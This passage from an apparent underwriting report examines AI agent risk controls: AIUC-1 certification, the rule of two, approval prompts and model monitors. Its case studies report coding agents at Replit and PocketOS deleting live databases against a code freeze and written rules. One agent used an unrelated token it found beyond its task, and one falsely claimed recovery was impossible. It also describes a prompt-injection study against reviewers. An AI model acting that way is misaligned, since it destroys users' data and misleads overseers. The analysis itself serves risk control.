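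To meet A008, a company can instruct the model not to write passwords into code, or it can scan each file and block any that contains one. Scanning is stronger because it works even if the model ignores instructions, though only for the password patterns the scanner recognises. The standard presents these as alternatives, so an underwriter should find out which one the customer chose. Sandboxing, which confines the code an agent runs to a closed-off part of the system, remains optional under B006, although it would limit the damage from a bad command more directly than either of the new requirements.

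### What the quarterly tests measure

The six outside tests cover adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, customer-defined risks, hallucinations and tool calls. Most sample the model's behaviour. No setting can guarantee that a voice agent will describe a refund policy correctly, so a tester asks about it in many ways and counts the errors. AIUC-1 therefore doesn't rest on configuration alone, and AIUC doesn't claim it does.

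The tool-call test examines the model and the configuration together, which makes its results harder to interpret. AIUC's example is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The auditor reviews the list of approved tools, the transaction limits and the records, and a tester then tries to make the agent break the rules.

Suppose the limit is $200 and the tester asks for a $5,000 refund 200 times. One agent declines every time. Another tries to issue the refund 12 times, and the payment system blocks every attempt. Neither test ends with an unauthorised refund, but only the second provides evidence that the limit works. The first agent might have no working limit, and might start paying out when the developer updates the model. An insurer should therefore ask separately how many times the agent attempted a forbidden refund and how many of those attempts were blocked. These two figures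 correspond to *a* and *f* in the formula for expected loss, although a rate measured under attack is no guide to the rate in ordinary work.

The timing of tests is another weakness. If the developer changes the model the day after a test, the next one may be nearly three months away. The standard partly covers this gap by having companies decide which changes need formal approval and test those changes themselves. AIUC's examples include the choice of model and any change that moves performance on the company's own evaluations by 10 percent. A change that makes a rare but costly failure more likely could stay below that threshold. In the earlier invented example, a model update multiplied the expected loss by five but lowered the share of tasks without a harmful attempt by only 0.04 percentage points.

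A company also can't approve a change it hasn't heard about, and the AIUC-1 requirement on checking model suppliers covers data handling, security and compliance, but not advance notice of updates. In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC lists a supplier's duty to give notice of changes among the evidence for high-risk uses, and names a new model version as a reason to reassess the affected controls.

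### What underwriters should ask, and the rule of two

An AIUC-1 report gives underwriters some of the information that Trout and colleagues want them to collect. Underwriters would ask about the five controls, how well the company's staff understand AI, and who is responsible for it. They would use any existing audit report to speed up the work.

They ask about governance because of a mismatch between two surveys. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in the other said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two groups answered different questions, so the gap doesn't measure the underwriters' error, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a customer manages AI risk adequately.

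They want insurers to conduct or require chaos testing where it applies, in addition to performance evaluations and red teaming. In a chaos test, engineers deliberately break part of a system to see how the rest responds. They might cut off the agent's access to payment records and watch whether it stops, hands over to staff or continues by guessing. Such a test would provide evidence of how the fallback works in practice, which a written failure plan can't provide.

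The clearest difference between the two lists is the rule of two, which bars any agent from having all three of these powers: taking untrusted input, accessing non-public data, and communicating externally or making material changes. AIUC-1 has requirements on data access and on actions but none on combining them.

A letting agency's phone agent shows how the rule works. It takes calls from strangers, reads tenants' files and sends documents by email. If a caller claims to be a tenant's accountant and asks for her bank details, only the model's judgement protects them, because the agent has all three powers. If the agency removes the agent's access to tenants' files, the caller can still book false viewings and waste staff time, but can't get the bank details.

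An agent that talks to the public takes untrusted input and communicates externally. Those are the two powers the rule allows it, so it may not see any private data and couldn't tell a tenant her own rent balance. The agency could have separate software check the caller's identity and give the agent only that caller's record. This would break the rule as written, but tricking the agent would expose one file instead of thousands, and an insurer might reasonably accept the exception.

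The rule also does little about ordinary mistakes. An agent that can read and change private rent records, but never sees outside material, has only two powers. It can still misread an instruction from staff and overwrite every record. Permissions and backups are needed to deal with that risk.

### Whether AIUC can judge its own standard

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the recurring tests, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. Under SOC 2, by contrast, the auditor issues the report directly, as the AI Era wiki points out. Under AIUC's standard, companies are to appoint "expert third parties" for the tests and keep records of their independence. AIUC is independent of the company it tests, but it gains when more companies earn certificates. The wiki also lists ElevenLabs as a technical contributor to the standard under which it was certified. Its involvement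 may have made the requirements for voice agents more realistic, but also easier for ElevenLabs to meet.

The Moody's comparison is awkward for AIUC because companies that issue bonds pay for their own credit ratings, and many people blamed this arrangement for the generous ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The outside auditors, Schellman and BSI, are a partial safeguard because they have their own reputations to protect, but they need AIUC's accreditation to do this work.

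AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says that certificates should inform a company's judgement, not replace it. It also warns that reliance on a few testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". This warning is important for insurers. If AIUC's tests miss a certain kind of attack, every certified customer may have the same weakness, and their claims could arrive together. Certifying every customer could therefore add to an insurer's accumulation risk.

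AIUC replies to the independence objection that insurance gives the people setting the requirements a reason to get them right. Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance matters because it gives companies a financial reason to lower the risk. An ordinary auditor collects its fee whether or not the customer later has an accident, but an insurer has to pay for accidents and so wants to know which safeguards prevent them, as the malpractice insurers did when they studied anaesthesia claims.

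The strength of this reply depends on who pays the claims. TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy, but neither it nor ElevenLabs says what share of a loss, if any, falls on AIUC. As a hypothetical example, suppose a certifier earns $65,000 in fees and commission from a customer whose expected claims are $200,000 a year. If outside insurers pay all the claims, the certifier gains $65,000 by approving a customer it should have refused. If the certifier pays 20 percent of the claims, or $40,000, it still gains $25,000. It loses money only if its share exceeds 32.5 percent. An underwriter should therefore ask AIUC for the real figures.

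The insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories had a more direct incentive than a certifier that bears no share of the losses, because they paid for the fires themselves. Such a certifier would still suffer if its certificates proved worthless, because insurers would stop accepting them, but this would happen slowly, since claims take time to arrive. Even bearing the full losses doesn't guarantee good requirements. Cyber insurers paid for ransomware attacks and still relied on questionnaires for years. An insurer also has no direct financial stake in losses above the policy limit or in harms the policy doesn't cover.

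The report by Trout and colleagues can't settle the matter for AIUC, because four of its 37 authors work there, including the lead author and Kvist. The others come from insurers, universities and AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but the report notes that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim, except for the lead author. It recommends that reinsurers encourage insurers to treat certain standards as a sign of lower risk, and possibly as a minimum condition of cover. It also recommends that governments recognise effective private standards in their guidance or purchasing rules. Both steps would bring AIUC business. That doesn't make either a bad idea, but an insurer should want independent evidence.

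Claims data would be the most useful evidence, but no public figures yet link AIUC-1 certification to fewer or smaller claims, and there may be none for some time. AI Era lists three certified organisations: ElevenLabs, the automation company UiPath and the customer-service company Intercom. Suppose certification halved the share of customers with a claim each year, from 4 percent to 2 percent. An insurer would need about 1,140 certified customers and as many uncertified ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference in one year, at the usual level of statistical confidence. It would also have to allow for the possibility that careful companies seek certification first, as they probably did with MFA. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about several earlier certifications, expects AIUC-1 to settle over several cycles, as auditors compete and buyers become more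 demanding.

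## Three automated losses: Knight Capital, Replit and PocketOS

No public claims data yet show which controls reduce AI losses, so insurers have to learn from accidents. Three accidents are documented well enough to ask what an inspector could have checked the day before and how much difference the right setting would have made. Knight Capital's loss in 2012 came from trading software that did not use AI. At Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026, AI coding agents deleted live databases.

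### Knight Capital's order router

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its automatic router, SMARS, split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, investigated the loss and published *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

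The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it from sending orders once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. On the eighth, the switch still started Power Peg, which no longer stopped sending orders when a customer's order was filled.

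On 1 August 2012 Power Peg processed 212 customer orders and sent millions of orders to the market. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. An inspector who read only a list of limits might have missed this, but could have found it by pushing the account over $2 million in a trial run and checking whether orders still went out. Staff were supposed to watch positions on a screen that did not display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the account growing soon after the market opened but could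 not quickly tell where the trades came from. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because one of its trading groups already had them for some strategies.

Knight also had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff with an error that read "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

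A loss of $460 million in 45 minutes works out at about $10.2 million a minute. If the loss had grown at a steady rate, an earlier stop would have had these effects:

| Router stops after | Loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $307 million |
| 30 minutes | $307 million | $153 million |

The actual loss grew unevenly. While looking for the fault, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too. If most of the damage came after that, stopping early would have saved even more than the table suggests. The final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares.

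The same assumption allows a rough estimate of what the $2 million limit could have done. Knight's unwanted positions grew to $6.65 billion, or roughly $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have stopped the router within the first second. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its positions, which on $2 million would have been $140,000. The account held several kinds of positions, so a hard stop at $2 million might have interrupted legitimate trading. But even a limit of $200 million would have avoided nearly the whole loss, stopping the router after about 80 seconds with a loss of around $14 million.

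### The market access rule

American law already required Knight to have an enforced limit. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, and Knight had to comply with its main provisions from July 2011. The rule covers any broker with direct access to an exchange, including one that lets customers trade through its connection and may know nothing about how their trading programs work. The broker must put controls between the program and the exchange, and these must work whatever the program's code does.

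The broker must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. It must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier orders. It must describe these controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for that certificate.

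Knight's monitoring screen showed positions after the trades had happened, so it could not stop an order that would break a limit, and the SEC found that this did not satisfy the rule. An AI deployer who receives a daily report of an agent's payments has the same problem, because the report may lead to an investigation but can't block a payment.

The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year when the accident happened. Knight had reviewed its controls, but mostly by listing the ones it had and confirming that they worked. The reviewers did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, so they never noticed that it lacked a stop. An insurance inspector who works through a customer's own list of controls could make the same mistake. It is better to start with a bad event, such as the router sending the same order a million times, and ask which control would stop it.

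In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule required him to certify that the controls themselves complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error, and correcting it would not have put a limit on the router.

An earlier loss, in October 2011, was a better clue. One of Knight's trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. An insurer that asked about Knight's past incidents and what Knight changed after each one would have had reason to look further.

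Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 percent of the trading loss. The risk of losing hundreds of millions had not led Knight to install a stop, so the risk of a fine that size probably wouldn't have either. The rule is a good model for limits on AI agents, but Knight's case shows that someone also has to test the limits.

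### Replit and the code freeze

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs software from plain-language instructions. NDTV reported that Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was using it in a 12-day coding experiment in July 2025. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software, but the agent deleted his production database, which holds a system's live data. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the agent also had a standing instruction to show him all proposed changes before making them.

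Both the freeze and the standing instruction were text that the model read. Such text can make a deletion less likely, but the database doesn't enforce it. If the agent sends a delete command from an account with permission to delete, the database carries it out. The database does check the account's permissions for each command. If the agent's account can only read the live data, the database rejects the deletion, whether the model has forgotten the freeze, misunderstood it or followed someone else's instructions.

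The difference grows as the agent does more work. Suppose an agent obeys a freeze in 99.99 percent of tasks, which would be an excellent result in most tests. Over 20,000 tasks, it will break the freeze twice on average, and the chance of at least one violation is about 86 percent. A working read-only permission blocks every such attempt, so the insurer doesn't have to estimate how often the model obeys.

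An inspector could have checked the freeze in a few minutes by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to delete an empty test table from the live database. A successful deletion would have shown that the freeze was only an instruction and did not restrict the agent's access.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The company began to automatically separate development databases, where programmers try things out, from production databases. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Masad said this would "prevent this categorically". That claim is reasonable if the agent's credentials work only in the development database. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Replit was also developing a planning-only mode, in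 which users could work with the agent without risk to their live software. An underwriter can't judge how strong such a mode is from its name. It is a permission if the software withholds the tools that make changes, but only another instruction if the model is told not to use them.

Lemkin got his data back through a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, although the agent had told him recovery was impossible. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* shows his later post that the rollback "did work". If he had believed the agent and given up, he would have lost the data permanently. Staff therefore need a recovery procedure that they have tried themselves and can follow without asking the agent.

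Users should also save the evidence before rolling back. According to the platform's description, quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, a rollback covers database changes, edits and the context of the AI conversation, so a user who rolls back first could lose part of the record of what went wrong.

### PocketOS and the domain token

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on Friday, 24 April 2026. The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It searched for another credential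 and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosted its systems. The agent used it to delete the volume, or storage disk, that held the database, in a single request that took nine seconds.

Railway's backups of the volume disappeared with it, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

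Crane blames Cursor and Railway. PocketOS had written safety rules for the agent, and Cursor had its own rule against destructive commands, but Crane concludes that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing." (A system prompt is the set of instructions a model receives before each task.) He wants suppliers to enforce such rules in the token system and in the software that carries out deletions. He also says Railway's tokens had no limits, so a token for managing domains could delete anything.

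Railway disputes the last point. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says it offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that project tokens could be restricted to a single environment. PocketOS's token had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave a token more access than it needed.

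An outside programmer tested Railway's tokens for The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a column about software failures, and found both sides partly right. The narrowest token is restricted to one environment, but it can do anything there. If PocketOS had used a staging-only token, the agent could not have deleted the live database with it. But if the company needed the token to manage its live service's domains, even the narrowest one would have allowed the deletion, because no Railway project token allowed changes to domains while forbidding deletions.

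An inspector could have discovered this by creating an empty volume and trying to delete it with the domain token. Finding the token would have been harder, because nobody had given it to the agent. A list of the tools that PocketOS had connected to Cursor would not have included it. An inspector therefore has to search every file the agent can read for passwords and tokens, and find out what each one can do. The encrypted store that AIUC-1 recommends for an agent's credentials would help only if the company also moved its other tokens out of ordinary files.

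Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on its website, but the agent sent its request directly to Railway's software interface, where deletions took effect at once. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so the same 48-hour window would have left ample time to reverse the deletion. An inspector who tested only the website would have approved a safeguard that the agent could bypass. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* confirms that Railway has since extended the delay to direct requests.

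Crane would go further and require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a code sent to a person's phone. The Daily WTF is sceptical because most cloud companies treat a request with valid credentials as intentional, and it favours narrower, better-protected tokens instead. Railway's delay is a sensible compromise because scripts that legitimately delete old volumes can keep running, while a person has two days to notice a mistake.

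How the backups worked was also easy to check. According to Crane, Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters such as the loss of a data centre, but PocketOS could not rely on them in advance. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. The Daily WTF points out that the model had been given those rules and could generate a plausible apology from them. The text is therefore weak evidence of why the deletion happened. Railway's record of the request, which the agent did not write, is much better evidence of what happened.

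### Which controls would have helped

A simple limit on the loss explains why the same controls don't work equally well in all three cases:

Maximum loss = number of harmful actions before someone stops the system × largest loss from one action

A rate limit reduces the number of actions. Knight lost $460 million over 4 million trades, or about $115 per trade. At that average, a stop after 10,000 trades would have kept the loss to about $1.2 million. PocketOS lost its database through one request, which even a limit of one deletion a year would have allowed. A stop switch wouldn't have helped either, because the deletion was over before anyone knew.

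Restricting permissions reduces the largest loss that one action can cause. Suppose a company has ten regional databases, each of which would cost $300,000 to rebuild. Giving an agent a token for one region instead of all ten cuts the amount at risk from $3 million to $300,000. If the company also makes a nightly backup under a separate account, a deletion costs only the restoration and one day's lost entries, perhaps $10,000. These limits hold even if the model tries to delete everything, provided that three conditions are met, all of which an inspector can test: the model can't find a second token, it can't reach the backup, and the backup works.

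A backup's age also matters. If a rental company takes 400 bookings a day, a three-month-old backup leaves about 36,000 bookings to reconstruct, and a nightly backup leaves at most 400.

| Control | Knight Capital | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission scope | No effect | Would have prevented | Would have prevented |
| Human review point | Would have prevented | Would have prevented | Would have prevented |
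| Rate limit | Would have limited | No effect | No effect |
| Log | Would have prevented | No effect | No effect |
| Fallback procedure | Would have limited | Limited the loss | Would have limited |

Narrower permissions are rated "no effect" for Knight in the table because the router's job was to send orders. An enforced position limit counts as a rate limit in the table because it caps how much money the system can handle. The "would have prevented" rating for PocketOS assumes a token that could not delete the live volume, which may have been difficult to arrange with the tokens Railway offered.

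The review entries hold only if the reviewer would have caught the problem and refused, which is far from certain. At Knight, the review would have been a second technician checking the servers before the market opened, since no person could have approved millions of orders one by one. The SEC thought this check could have prevented the accident.

The log entry for Knight also rests on the assumption that someone would have read the 97 emails and acted on them. The emails arrived early enough to prevent the loss because the faulty installation produced errors before it produced trades. Replit and PocketOS had no comparable warning. A log of either deletion could have helped afterwards, but there was nothing to record until the data was gone.

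The two database cases therefore show that, for an agent that can delete or overwrite data, separate backups and narrow permissions should matter far more to an underwriter than a cap on the number of actions. The cap may be the most important control for an agent that makes many small payments or trades.

### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

Each of these accidents required both a harmful action and a setting that allowed it, so people can disagree about which one caused the loss. Amazon has taken the clearest position on this.

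In December 2025 an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that it lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Kiro reportedly determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*.

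Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon told the newspaper, according to The Decoder, that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports Amazon's statement that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users decide which actions it may take.

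These accounts are more compatible than the argument suggests. In its public statement, Amazon doesn't dispute that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's sources also blamed how people had used it. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent work without human intervention and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the access controls. But it now requires a second person to review access to production systems, which is consistent with its explanation.

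Amazon is right that a narrower role would have stopped the deletion no matter who attempted it, but the model may still have affected how likely the mistake was. Suppose engineers with the broad role make a destructive mistake once in 100,000 changes, and an agent with the same role makes one in 20,000. The role is equally misconfigured, but the agent causes five times as many accidents per change. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To price the risk, an insurer would need data comparing the mistake rates of engineers and agents doing similar work under the same permissions.

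A later incident in Amazon's retail business is harder to explain through an agent's permissions. In a second statement, Amazon said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again blamed user error, and said its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. The engineer made the change, so restricting the AI tool's access would not have prevented it. Limits on the engineer's account might have reduced the damage, but an inspector who examined only the AI tool's permissions would not have checked for those limits.

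The dispute matters little financially inside Amazon, which built the agent, used it and ran the cloud service. It was also fairly simple at Replit, which controlled both the agent and how the databases were separated. Masad accepted responsibility and promised Lemkin a refund.

PocketOS is a much more difficult case because four companies were involved. Anthropic trained the model, Cursor built the agent around it, Railway designed the tokens, and PocketOS left one in a file. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) notes that a cyber policy might not pay because there was no intruder. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at model providers while those remain uninsurable. Under such an exclusion, the insurer could avoid paying by blaming the model, so PocketOS would want to blame the token. Railway's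 records could establish that the token allowed the deletion, but not whether a different model would have searched for the token.

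## Approval prompts and human review

An approval prompt is a message that lets a person allow or refuse an AI agent's next action. Coding agents made these prompts familiar by stopping to show the user a command or file change before carrying it out. An inspector can confirm within minutes that the prompt works by giving the agent a task and refusing a command. But how much the prompt lowers *f*, the chance that a harmful attempt gets through, depends on how often the person notices that something is wrong.

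### How often users approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93 percent of approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent and suggests that many users click by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish that, because if one prompt in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.5 percent of them. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude offers before starting work, so they evidently read those, but they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

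Many users have also switched off some prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts bypassed.

Users give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who joined Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop.) Anthropic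 thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be true, but few of the listed reasons for interrupting suggest that the user had spotted a danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, or because the agent was slow or doing too much. Interrupting also would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to step in.

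The same publication also covers other companies' agents, using a sample of 998,481 actions taken through Anthropic's paid interface for software developers. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude classified the actions, and when Anthropic checked the results by hand, it found that Claude had wrongly labeled some actions as having human involvement, so the true share is probably lower.

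Prompts can also fail because they give the user too little information. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

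A developer can even remove the prompt from a deployment. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic started new Claude Code sessions on several plans in auto mode, where a second model checks the agent's actions and the user sees far fewer requests. Users who had already chosen a default kept it. If a small company truthfully told its insurer in July that staff approved every command, that could have stopped being true by September without the company changing anything. An insurer that relies on the prompt should therefore require the customer to set the permission mode centrally and check whether individual employees can override it.

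### What reviewers catch

Anthropic also measured how often people notice a bad request. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so developers working on a live database may do better. Some of the decline could also come from people who approve prompts quickly, since they reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic published the result while announcing auto mode, so it had a commercial reason to present manual review unfavorably.

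Reviewers make better decisions when the prompt gives them more information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted instructions lead it to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows the problem. The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, with one of four kinds of prompt.

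| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Exact action, user's original limits and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from the summary is uncertain, since the study's 95 percent interval runs from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the log or the summary. Even with the best prompt, people approved a quarter of the harmful requests when every other request was harmful.

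Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether setting rules in advance helps users stop unwanted actions. The study had 113 participants with no professional software background, who supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately let through about 40 percent of the seven. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and let through about 60 percent. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes when asked. An underwriter reading such settings can treat "never" as a limit on the agent, but the protection from "ask" depends on the person who answers.

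### Automation bias

Fatigue explains only part of these results. People also show automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. A reviewer who sees a request to delete an "unused" disk may assume the agent has checked whether anyone uses it, and approve the request without checking independently.

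The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they held a more favourable view of AI.

Expertise and a personal stake seem to reduce automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used paid online workers with little knowledge of the task or interest in the outcome. This is another reason to treat Anthropic's 13.6 percent as a warning rather than an estimate for every workplace. Evidence on time pressure is less consistent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites some earlier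 work in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and some in which it reduced reliance.

The reviewer also has to understand the request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company relied on approval prompts in Claude Code because most users were programmers who could read commands. For Cowork, its agent for general office work, Anthropic put a fixed boundary around the agent instead. An insurer should be similarly doubtful of a policy that has an accounts clerk approve database commands.

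### Code review under a growing load

Software companies have a second human check after the approval prompt. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI.

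The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. If those percentages start from the same months as the growth in volume, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number with a written comment also rose, by roughly two thirds, but reviewers couldn't keep up with the volume.

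He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed. This is mildly reassuring, but it can't show that human review was unnecessary, because automated review spread from about 19 to 84 percent of pull requests over the same period. The researchers also warn that counting reversals misses many defects and incidents. A fault like the one that brought down Knight Capital could remain in the code for years before anyone had reason to reverse it.

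Weaker evidence from other organisations supports the same conclusion. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people in 224 organisations reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. According to *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code approved 30.1 percent of it in their earlier reviews and 36.8 percent in their later ones, while their requests for changes halved. The reviewers may have become careless, or the agents may have improved.

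### An example with 200 prompts a day

In a hypothetical company, an agent produces 200 approval prompts a day, one of them for a harmful action. Over 100 working days, 40 of the harmful actions would be irreversible and cost $20,000 each, and the other 60 could be undone for $200 each. Ten of the daily prompts concern irreversible actions. The detection rates and times come from Hossain and colleagues' shortest prompt and their consequence summary.

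| What the company reviews | Harmful requests caught | Reviewing time per day | Irreversible harm let through | Loss over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200, short description | 45% | 54 minutes | 22 of 40 | $447,000 |
| All 200, consequence summary | 76% | 1 hour 51 minutes | 10 of 40 | $195,000 |
| Only the 10 irreversible, consequence summary | 76% | 6 minutes | 10 of 40 | $204,000 |

Reviewing only the irreversible actions lets all 60 reversible mistakes through, which adds $9,000 to the loss, but it saves about 175 hours of reviewing. This is worthwhile if the reviewer's time is worth more than about $52 an hour.

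These detection rates are optimistic for a person who sees one harmful request in 200. If the reviewer performed like Anthropic's testers, catching 17 percent of harmful requests in the first 50 prompts and 5 percent afterwards, the average over the day would be 8 percent and the loss about $747,000. Cutting the queue to ten would keep the reviewer at 17 percent, but the loss would still be $676,000. A shorter queue therefore helps mainly if the company uses the time saved to examine each request properly, for example by having a second person check what a deletion would remove.

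Ten in 200 is a cautious assumption. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible, although agents usually ask about riskier actions than average. Someone still has to sort the actions correctly, which can be difficult. At Railway, the same deletion was reversible from the website but not through the software interface. A company can also reduce the number of prompts by confining the agent. Anthropic cut prompts by 84 percent when it let Claude Code work freely inside a sandbox. The same reduction would leave 32 of the 200.

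### A model as the reviewer

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, or 89 percent. The human testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding their judgement to the automated check would have raised the block rate by about half a percentage point.

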